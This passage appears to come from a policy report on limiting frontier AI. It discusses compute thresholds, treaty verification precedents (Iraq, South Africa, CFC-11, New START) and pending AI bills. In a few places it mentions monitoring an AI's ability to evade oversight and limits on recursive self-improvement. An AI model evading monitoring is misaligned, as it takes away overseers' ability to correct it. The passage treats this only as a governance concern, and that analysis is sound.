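Lawmakers could write a rule that lowers a ceiling automatically, for instance by dividing it by six every year. Developers would know the ceiling years ahead, and nobody could lobby a regulator to change it. But lawmakers would have to guess the rate. If they chose six and the true rate was four, the ceiling would be 3.4 times too low after three years. If the true rate was twenty, it would be 37 times too high.

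Lowering a threshold over time also brings ever smaller developers under it. A threshold that starts at 32,000 chips for 90 days would be down to 150 chips after three years and 25 after four, which a start-up or a university department can afford. These developers would have to keep records, admit inspectors and give up some projects that nobody considers dangerous, such as large models of proteins or weather, unless the rule exempted them. Inspectors would have far more sites to visit and would raise more false alarms.

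The alternative is to let a regulator revise the number. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed this. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the original definition would have stayed in force if the responsible agency had adopted nothing by January 2027, so a slow regulator could not have left the law without a threshold. But when the threshold can change, developers cannot be sure which rules will apply to a model they are planning. A regulator that can tighten a limit can usually loosen it too, so the limit's durability depends on the regulator's independence. The regulator also needs private compute figures from the companies, because public estimates have been far off.

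Opponents tend to attack the power to update thresholds early. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly describes a version in which the attorney general could update the definition of a large developer to keep up with technology. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Another concession raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislatures can take years to pass such a bill, and at a rate of sixfold a year, a two-year delay amounts to a factor of 36.

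A threshold based on measured capability does not go out of date in this way. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), writing for California's attorney general, describes a proposed ballot measure under which a new state commission would define such a threshold. But a model's capability can't be measured until the model exists, so a developer might discover a breach only after building a forbidden model. Whoever chooses the tests can also shift the threshold. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Their scale could also support a limit on the pace of progress. In simulations, it usually revealed a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the cases where nothing had changed. Any capability threshold also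 depends on tests that bring out everything a model can do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can forecast it. But it doesn't reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137, according to oaoage. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

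Developers could manipulate loss too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

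Larsen and colleagues would still accept a limit on loss as one of several measures. Kaplan favours tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would restrict the share of compute that goes to AI research, require minimum spending on safety, delay the use of new models in research and possibly cap capability, with the government adjusting the limits over time. A developer who finds a way round one limit would still face the others. But inspectors would need access to budgets, research logs and test results as well as chip counts, and the fixed cost of supplying these is hardest for small companies to bear.

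Thresholds based on company size do not go out of date when algorithms improve, but they are a poor measure of what a company's models can do. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative, lists a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or whatever figure a commission sets instead, alongside size thresholds such as $500 million in annual AI research spending and 500 AI employees.

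How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends heavily on whether a developer must meet all of its tests or only one. SB 1047 combined two tests for fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone has trained further. The agency could have lowered the compute figure to any level, but the rule would still have applied only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. That condition protects small developers, but the rule stops covering a dangerous capability once someone can add it for $9 million. If meeting either test were enough, the rule would still cover the cheaper model, but it would also cover many small developers whose work is harmless.

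## What earlier bans on dangerous technologies show

Limits on AI are too new for anyone to know which kinds last. Governments have decades of experience with limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The same questions apply to each: what governments banned, how compliance was checked, what the checks missed, what changed afterwards, and whether the limit lasted.

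### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through "safeguards", a system of accounts and inspections. Until the 1990s its inspectors mostly compared a state's records of nuclear material with the material itself.

Iraq was an early member, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They saw little more than a quarter of the site, as Thorne (1992), a former IAEA inspector, recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

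After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear holdings and admit inspectors. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. At the Tarmiya plant, inspectors noticed electrical equipment far too large for making transformers, the plant's declared purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha just after the first inspection team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Americans who had worked on it helped interpret pictures of Tarmiya.

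The second team arrived unannounced at a military camp, where guards refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. They also estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. A secret project can evidently employ thousands of people for a decade without any of them exposing it.

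Iraq's declaration had been largely correct, and after the war inspectors soon located most of the material they had been monitoring. But the declaration was far from complete, and the old system gave inspectors few ways to find that out. Even after they gained new powers, Iraq denied any work on weapons design until October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and released much more information only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

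### South Africa's dismantled arsenal

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It declared several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium but did not mention that the uranium came from weapons. Other governments asked the IAEA to verify that the declaration was complete.

Inspectors could do this because uranium does not disappear. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and separates it into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and waste with little of it. The amounts have to balance:

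uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If a plant's records imply more product than the state has declared, either the measurements are wrong or someone has hidden some of the product. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, inspectors describe reconstructing 15 years of production with hand calculators. They could do this only because the operators had kept records for longer than the rules required. Forensic laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and all confirmed that the records were authentic.

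In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" at two South African enrichment plants. The following March, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the country's nuclear weapons programme. The lead inspector, Demetrius Perricos, says in the interviews that the agency would otherwise have had to announce the programme itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need. By September 1993 the figures for that uranium matched once the weapons material was included.

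South Africa also gave inspectors written permission to go "anytime, anyplace". They visited a test shaft in the Kalahari desert and had it filled in, and tried to take a random sample from thousands of waste drums. The IAEA credits the result to this openness as well as to its own efforts. South Africa wanted other countries to believe it, whereas Iraq obstructed inspectors.

Even so, the IAEA took much longer to reach a judgement on the whole country. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency's statement for 2010, 19 years after the first declaration, was the first to include South Africa among the states where it found no sign of undeclared activity.

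### The Additional Protocol and the "broader conclusion"

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors legal authority to look for undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it must report on all its nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" with 24 hours' notice, or certain declared facilities with two hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust. A few particles of uranium may show that someone enriched it there, even if the equipment is gone.

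The protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. For these states, the agency can conclude either that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities or that all nuclear material did. It can draw the second, "broader conclusion" only if inspectors have found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

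In its latest count, for 2025, the IAEA found no sign of hidden nuclear work in 75 states. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) adds that the agency was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the protocol. The agency therefore has the legal tools to search for hidden work in 138 countries but has reached that conclusion for only a little over half of them. Most of the rest are under no particular suspicion. Evaluating a whole country takes years, and the agency has to renew the conclusion annually. It could not draw one for Ukraine for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material.

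The broader conclusion is the closest existing model for a finding that something prohibited is not happening. It draws on satellite images, trade records, samples and visits together, because no single inspection could support it. But "no indication" means only that inspectors found no sign of prohibited activity, so the earlier caution about clean years also applies here.

A right to inspect also works only while the inspected state respects it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and a year later the IAEA (2026) still could not verify the whereabouts of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable". The European Union says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into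 one of its enrichment plants or shown them the plant's design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency can still report exactly what it can no longer verify, which at least warns other governments.

### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the five when the convention came into force.

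The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts suspected a leak but could not prove it. It was only after the Soviet Union collapsed that outside scientists could map the victims along a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments their first detailed account from inside the programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international agreements, attributes the convention's failure to the lack of verification and to reliance on states' own reports.

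Inspectors might not have done much better, because biology is hard to inspect. A fermenter can grow vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and a laboratory can destroy an illegal culture in hours and regrow it from a tiny sample. During the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would expose commercial secrets and defensive research without catching cheats. Its objection is an example of the conflict between transparency and security described earlier.

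Governments took up verification again in 2022. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the talks in Geneva, negotiators had agreed on 93.5 per cent of their draft, formally or informally, by the end of August. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions. The United States objected to wording about legally binding measures, India wanted any verification to apply equally to every member, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block the outcome. The final session is due to open on 7 December 2026. The draft proposes a further working group to discuss verification, so adopting it would not create an inspectorate.

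CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading in the way many people feared. A prohibition can make a weapon disreputable and give officials a reason to refuse to fund it, even if nobody checks compliance. But it is most likely to restrain countries in this way if they did not badly want the weapon.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

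The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has much stronger provisions. Its 193 members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and destroy them, and must also declare industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction of the declared stockpiles, which ended in July 2023 when the United States finished destroying its own. They also make routine visits to industrial plants to check whether declarations are correct.

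The convention uses challenge inspections to test whether members' declarations are complete. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, which takes three quarters of its members. Otherwise the inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and has no right to refuse. It can negotiate limits on what inspectors see, such as covering equipment or allowing them only into rooms chosen at random. It can also keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough to move a small amount of material.

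No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused other members of violating it. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal how its spies identified the site. If inspectors find nothing, it will look foolish and the suspect will look innocent, and it can expect a request against itself in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but every year without one makes a request seem more hostile. The IAEA's visits to undeclared places under the Additional Protocol are more routine, because the agency decides on them itself and no government has to make an accusation.

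Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 other countries had shipped them abroad for destruction. But inspectors' samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared. An OPCW team spent the next decade asking about such gaps, and Syria kept amending its declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had meanwhile continued to use chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the programme might have involved more than 100 further sites, in addition to the fewer than 30 that Assad had declared.

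The inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, so detection was not the main failure. They could not make Syria reveal the rest, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from penalties.

### How scientists traced an ozone-destroying gas

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of them is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Rich countries had to end production by 1996 and other countries by 2010, apart from a few exemptions. Each government reports its own figures to a secretariat, which has no inspectors.

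The most important check is on the air itself. CFC-11 survives for about fifty years and spreads around the globe, so scientists can measure it at remote stations and calculate total emissions:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

The last term is the amount that sunlight destroys each year. If the total in the air falls by less than that, somebody is releasing more. Governments were reporting almost no production, and old foam and refrigerators had less and less gas left to leak, so emissions should have declined. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012.

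This calculation could not show where the gas was coming from. Other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, where the concentration jumped when the wind came from certain directions. By running weather models backwards, they traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheap. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

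This is probably the most encouraging case for detecting hidden breaches. Outsiders found the emissions without entering any factory, and later observed that they had stopped. But they took about five years to notice the emissions, and they could not locate the source of the rest of the rise because too few monitoring stations were close enough to other possible sources.

### The end of New START

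The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two countries exchanged data, inspected each other's bases at short notice and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Wasil and colleagues note that its predecessor, START I, went further, with inspectors stationed permanently outside missile factories.

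Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but they could no longer check each other in the same way. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Putin had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year, and that the United States never formally answered. Russia then said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic weapons, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*.

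New START had a fixed term of ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. American officials also complained that it left out Russia's shorter-range and newer weapons and China's growing arsenal. Neither country's reason for leaving was that inspectors had found too many warheads on the other side. The treaty's commission could act only if both governments agreed, so it could not keep the terms up to date or stop either from withdrawing.

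### What the lasting limits shared

The limits that have held up best tend to share four features: violations leave a physical trace, inspectors have the right to look beyond declared sites, a substitute exists for what was banned, and an institution keeps working between crises.

| Limit | Physical trace | Looking beyond declared sites | Substitute | Institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
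| Nuclear safeguards | Strong, but often only near the site | Yes, in states with the protocol | Help with civil nuclear technology | Large inspectorate | In force since 1970, with several secret programmes |
| Biological weapons | Faint | No | Other weapons | Small support unit | In force since 1975, with one vast breach |
| Ozone | In air worldwide | Not needed | Other chemicals | Secretariat, fund and expert panels | In force since 1989, with a large breach found and stopped |
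| Chemical weapons | Residues in soil and blood | Yes, but never requested | Other weapons | Inspectorate | In force since 1997, with repeated use by Syria |
| New START | Missiles and silos visible from space | Satellites only | None | Two-country commission | Expired in 2026 |

Physical evidence of a violation is most useful when it crosses borders. CFC-11 drifted to stations in other countries, whereas inspectors had to enter Tarmiya to notice its electrical equipment. The right to investigate further matters most when inspectors can use it routinely. They can under the Additional Protocol but not through challenge inspections, and this is the main practical difference between the two.

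Substitutes reduce the temptation to cheat. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. The weapons treaties offer a weaker kind of substitute, with the IAEA and the OPCW helping members with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. Wasil and colleagues see this help as an incentive to join.

An institution can also keep a limit up to date. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the change binds every member without a new treaty. Members have done this several times. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues record accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the group's control lists.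 A single member could likewise block changes to a compute threshold that needed unanimous agreement.

The table also shows that compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty to last. New START had far better checks than the Biological Weapons Convention but lapsed after 15 years, while the convention has lasted for more than 50. The convention may have lasted partly because it had no inspectors to reveal the Soviet programme, so members could go on believing in the ban.

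### Where AI differs

The right precedent for a limit on AI depends on what the limit applies to. A ceiling on training compute resembles a limit on uranium enrichment, because both activities require scarce equipment and a lot of electricity. A ban on a line of research is closer to the ban on biological weapons, since a small team could break either one in an ordinary building.

Even a large training run leaves a less distinctive trace than the banned chemicals did. Scientists can tell from a fresh plume of CFC-11 that someone is releasing it, but a data centre's heat and power use show only that it is computing something.

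Computation also leaves no substance to weigh. Inspectors in South Africa could compare records with the metal in a vault, because the plants could not have produced more uranium-235 than went into them. Chip-hours can be added up similarly, but the finished model has no mass to confirm the total, and its owner can copy it without using up the original. The same inspectors faced the copying problem with South Africa's bomb designs. They trucked the programme's papers into the desert and burned them, but Perricos says they could not know whether any copies remained.

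Slow detection would also do more harm with AI. At the sixfold yearly rate estimated earlier, the compute a violator needs would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 during a five-year delay like the one with CFC-11, and inspectors might be looking for a large data centre that the violator no longer needed.

Nuclear safeguards are also a poor guide to whether the leading powers would accept such checks, because they mainly bind countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, let the IAEA apply safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind those two countries above all. Treaties such as New START, in which the strongest powers limited each other's arsenals, are a better comparison, and they have tended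 to depend on relations between those powers.

Substitutes may also be harder to find for advanced AI than for CFCs. Refrigerators work just as well without CFC-11, but companies want more capable AI for much the same qualities that make it dangerous. Narrower systems could replace it for some purposes, such as predicting protein shapes, but a government seeking a lead over its rivals would not regard them as equivalent.

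### Why a few cases cannot settle cause

Four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and five treaties can illustrate at most five of those combinations. The features also tend to occur together. Governments that are content to give something up will accept inspectors, pay for an institution and develop alternatives, so a limit may last because its members wanted it to, and the inspections may only reflect that willingness. Any comparison between states that have and have not accepted the Additional Protocol has the same problem, because states with nothing to hide have the least reason to refuse it.

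The choice of cases also biases the lessons drawn from them. People who study AI governance pick famous treaties, mostly ones that came into force, so they miss the proposals that failed because nobody could agree on how to verify compliance. They also know only about the breaches that came to light. If the Soviet Union had survived and its scientists had kept quiet about its secret biological weapons program, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like proof that a ban can work without inspections.

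Comparisons within a single case are more persuasive. In Iraq, the same agency dealt with the same government before and after 1991, and found the programme once it had intelligence and could make surprise visits and enter undeclared sites. This is good evidence that wider access improves detection, but Iraq granted that access only after losing a war, so the case does not show that a government would grant it voluntarily.

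## What laws and bills on AI limit, and who checks

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and few forbid anything. The EU bans certain uses of AI, but no law in force there or in the United States limits how capable a model may be, how much compute a developer may use or how fast models may improve. Several American bills would let a regulator set such limits.

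### Laws already passed

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of uses, including social scoring, indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. National authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans are continuing limits because they have no expiry date and only new legislation can remove them. However, they don't restrict how capable a model developers can build.

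The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these fines in the EU's Court of Justice. However, the Act does not set a capability limit that applies to every model.

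Lawyers disagree about how early these powers begin, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On a broad reading, a company could train and test an extremely dangerous model for years, and the Commission could not intervene as long as the company sold nothing. Other parts of the Act support a narrower reading. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which can happen long before release, and must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether that phrase includes a laboratory test that reaches outside systems by accident. The broad reading would make a capability limit very hard to enforce, because a model has its capabilities before anyone sells it.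 On either reading, the Act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, so each company writes the standard it must meet. If a company promises not to release a model that would help novices build biological weapons, and then releases one, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can withdraw the promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The law requires no outside audit and gives nobody the power to stop a model. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that the way California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

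New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition. The final law largely follows California's, but it sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

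### Bills in Congress and in California

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- A developer that has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents.
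- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a framework and hire an auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that can see unredacted records at any time.

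Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these verifiers would judge whether the developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not whether the model stays within a fixed limit. A model could therefore pass with a considerable risk of disaster if its expected benefits were large enough. There is no accepted method for that calculation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist.

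The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines such a risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Keeping one model suspended for five years would take about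 twenty consecutive findings, so the power suits emergencies but would be a clumsy way to maintain a continuing limit.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Tests meant to show that a model lacks a capability will often be inconclusive. In such cases, the release would normally go ahead under the FRONTIER Act, because the government would have to make a finding to stop it, whereas under a licensing system it would wait until the regulator was satisfied. Both bills rely on private verifiers. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) for a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company.

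The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to authorising a continuing limit on AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In the wording they quote, companies specify the bounds themselves, so much would depend on whether CAISI could reject bounds it considered too loose.

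The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in that time.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The magazine's main objection, stated in the title, is that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. If products on sale already have the precursor traits, companies would have to withdraw them as well as forgo future systems. In September,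 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected neither this bill nor its rivals to move soon.

None of these federal proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a less restrictive approach. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would cover five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside reviewers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one.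 Waits of that length would allow at most four to six such rounds of improvement a year. Amodei rejects a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that developers can build it safely. The outline goes well beyond the transparency rules that Anthropic used to favour, which Amodei called "not enough" in June. At that time Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

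California's SB 27 includes a similar delay alongside its cap on the share of compute that goes to AI research. During the delay, a very large developer could still sell a new model, test it and use it for safety research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, say they believe it could meaningfully slow AI development. Mowshowitz mentions another California bill, SB 11, that would impose an outright moratorium.

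To enforce either waiting period, a regulator would need to know when the model's weights last changed and what the company's staff and AI agents had used the model for since then. Only the company's internal records would contain that information.

The table below compares the main statutes and bills, along with a draft that Anthropic circulated privately before Amodei published the November outline.

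| Law or bill | What it limits | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model, and appeal | How it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Listed uses, and risks from the largest models | EU legislators and the Commission | National authorities for uses, the Commission for models | The same bodies, with appeal to the courts | New EU law for the bans, Commission decision for the compute threshold |
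| SB 53 (in force) | Departures from the developer's own plan | The developer | Attorney general, with no required audit | Nobody | New state law |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mostly as SB 53 | The developer | State oversight office and attorney general | Nobody | New state law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (in committee, since revised) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department sets minimum rules | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and then the federal courts | Yearly review of rules, thresholds that can only rise, orders that lapse |
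| MONITOR Act (announced December 2026) | Release without approval | New Commerce regulator | Private verifiers | The regulator, with appeal to the courts | The regulator's rules |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Unsafe models, and possibly growth in capability or inputs | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce, with appeal to the courts | The department's standards, mostly starting after 18 months |
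| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (no vote) | Superintelligence and its listed precursors | Congress | Proposed new department | The ban applies directly, and courts hear disputes | Act of Congress |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (not introduced) | Imminent risk of mass casualties or damage | Congress | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Act of Congress |

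Some of these laws and bills also exempt government activity. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act similarly excludes military AI. Two countries could therefore each enforce a strict domestic limit on companies and still race each other in government laboratories.

### What keeps such controls lawful

In the United States, courts can strike down a limit if no statute gives the regulator the power to set it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An agency that tried to cap AI training under a general power to protect consumers would probably lose in court. CAISI would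 be in a much stronger position under the SAFE AI Act, which explicitly refers to bounds on capabilities and inputs.

Private verifiers raise a related problem, because Congress cannot give governmental power outright to a private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy program because a public agency kept control of the decisions. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern by allowing a verifier to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary but not to suspend it.

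The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to inspections of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as they selected the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The random visits that inspection theory recommends could meet this test. Courts allow searches without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard for cars. A law on AI would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it let inspectors get a warrant from a judge quickly and without warning the company.

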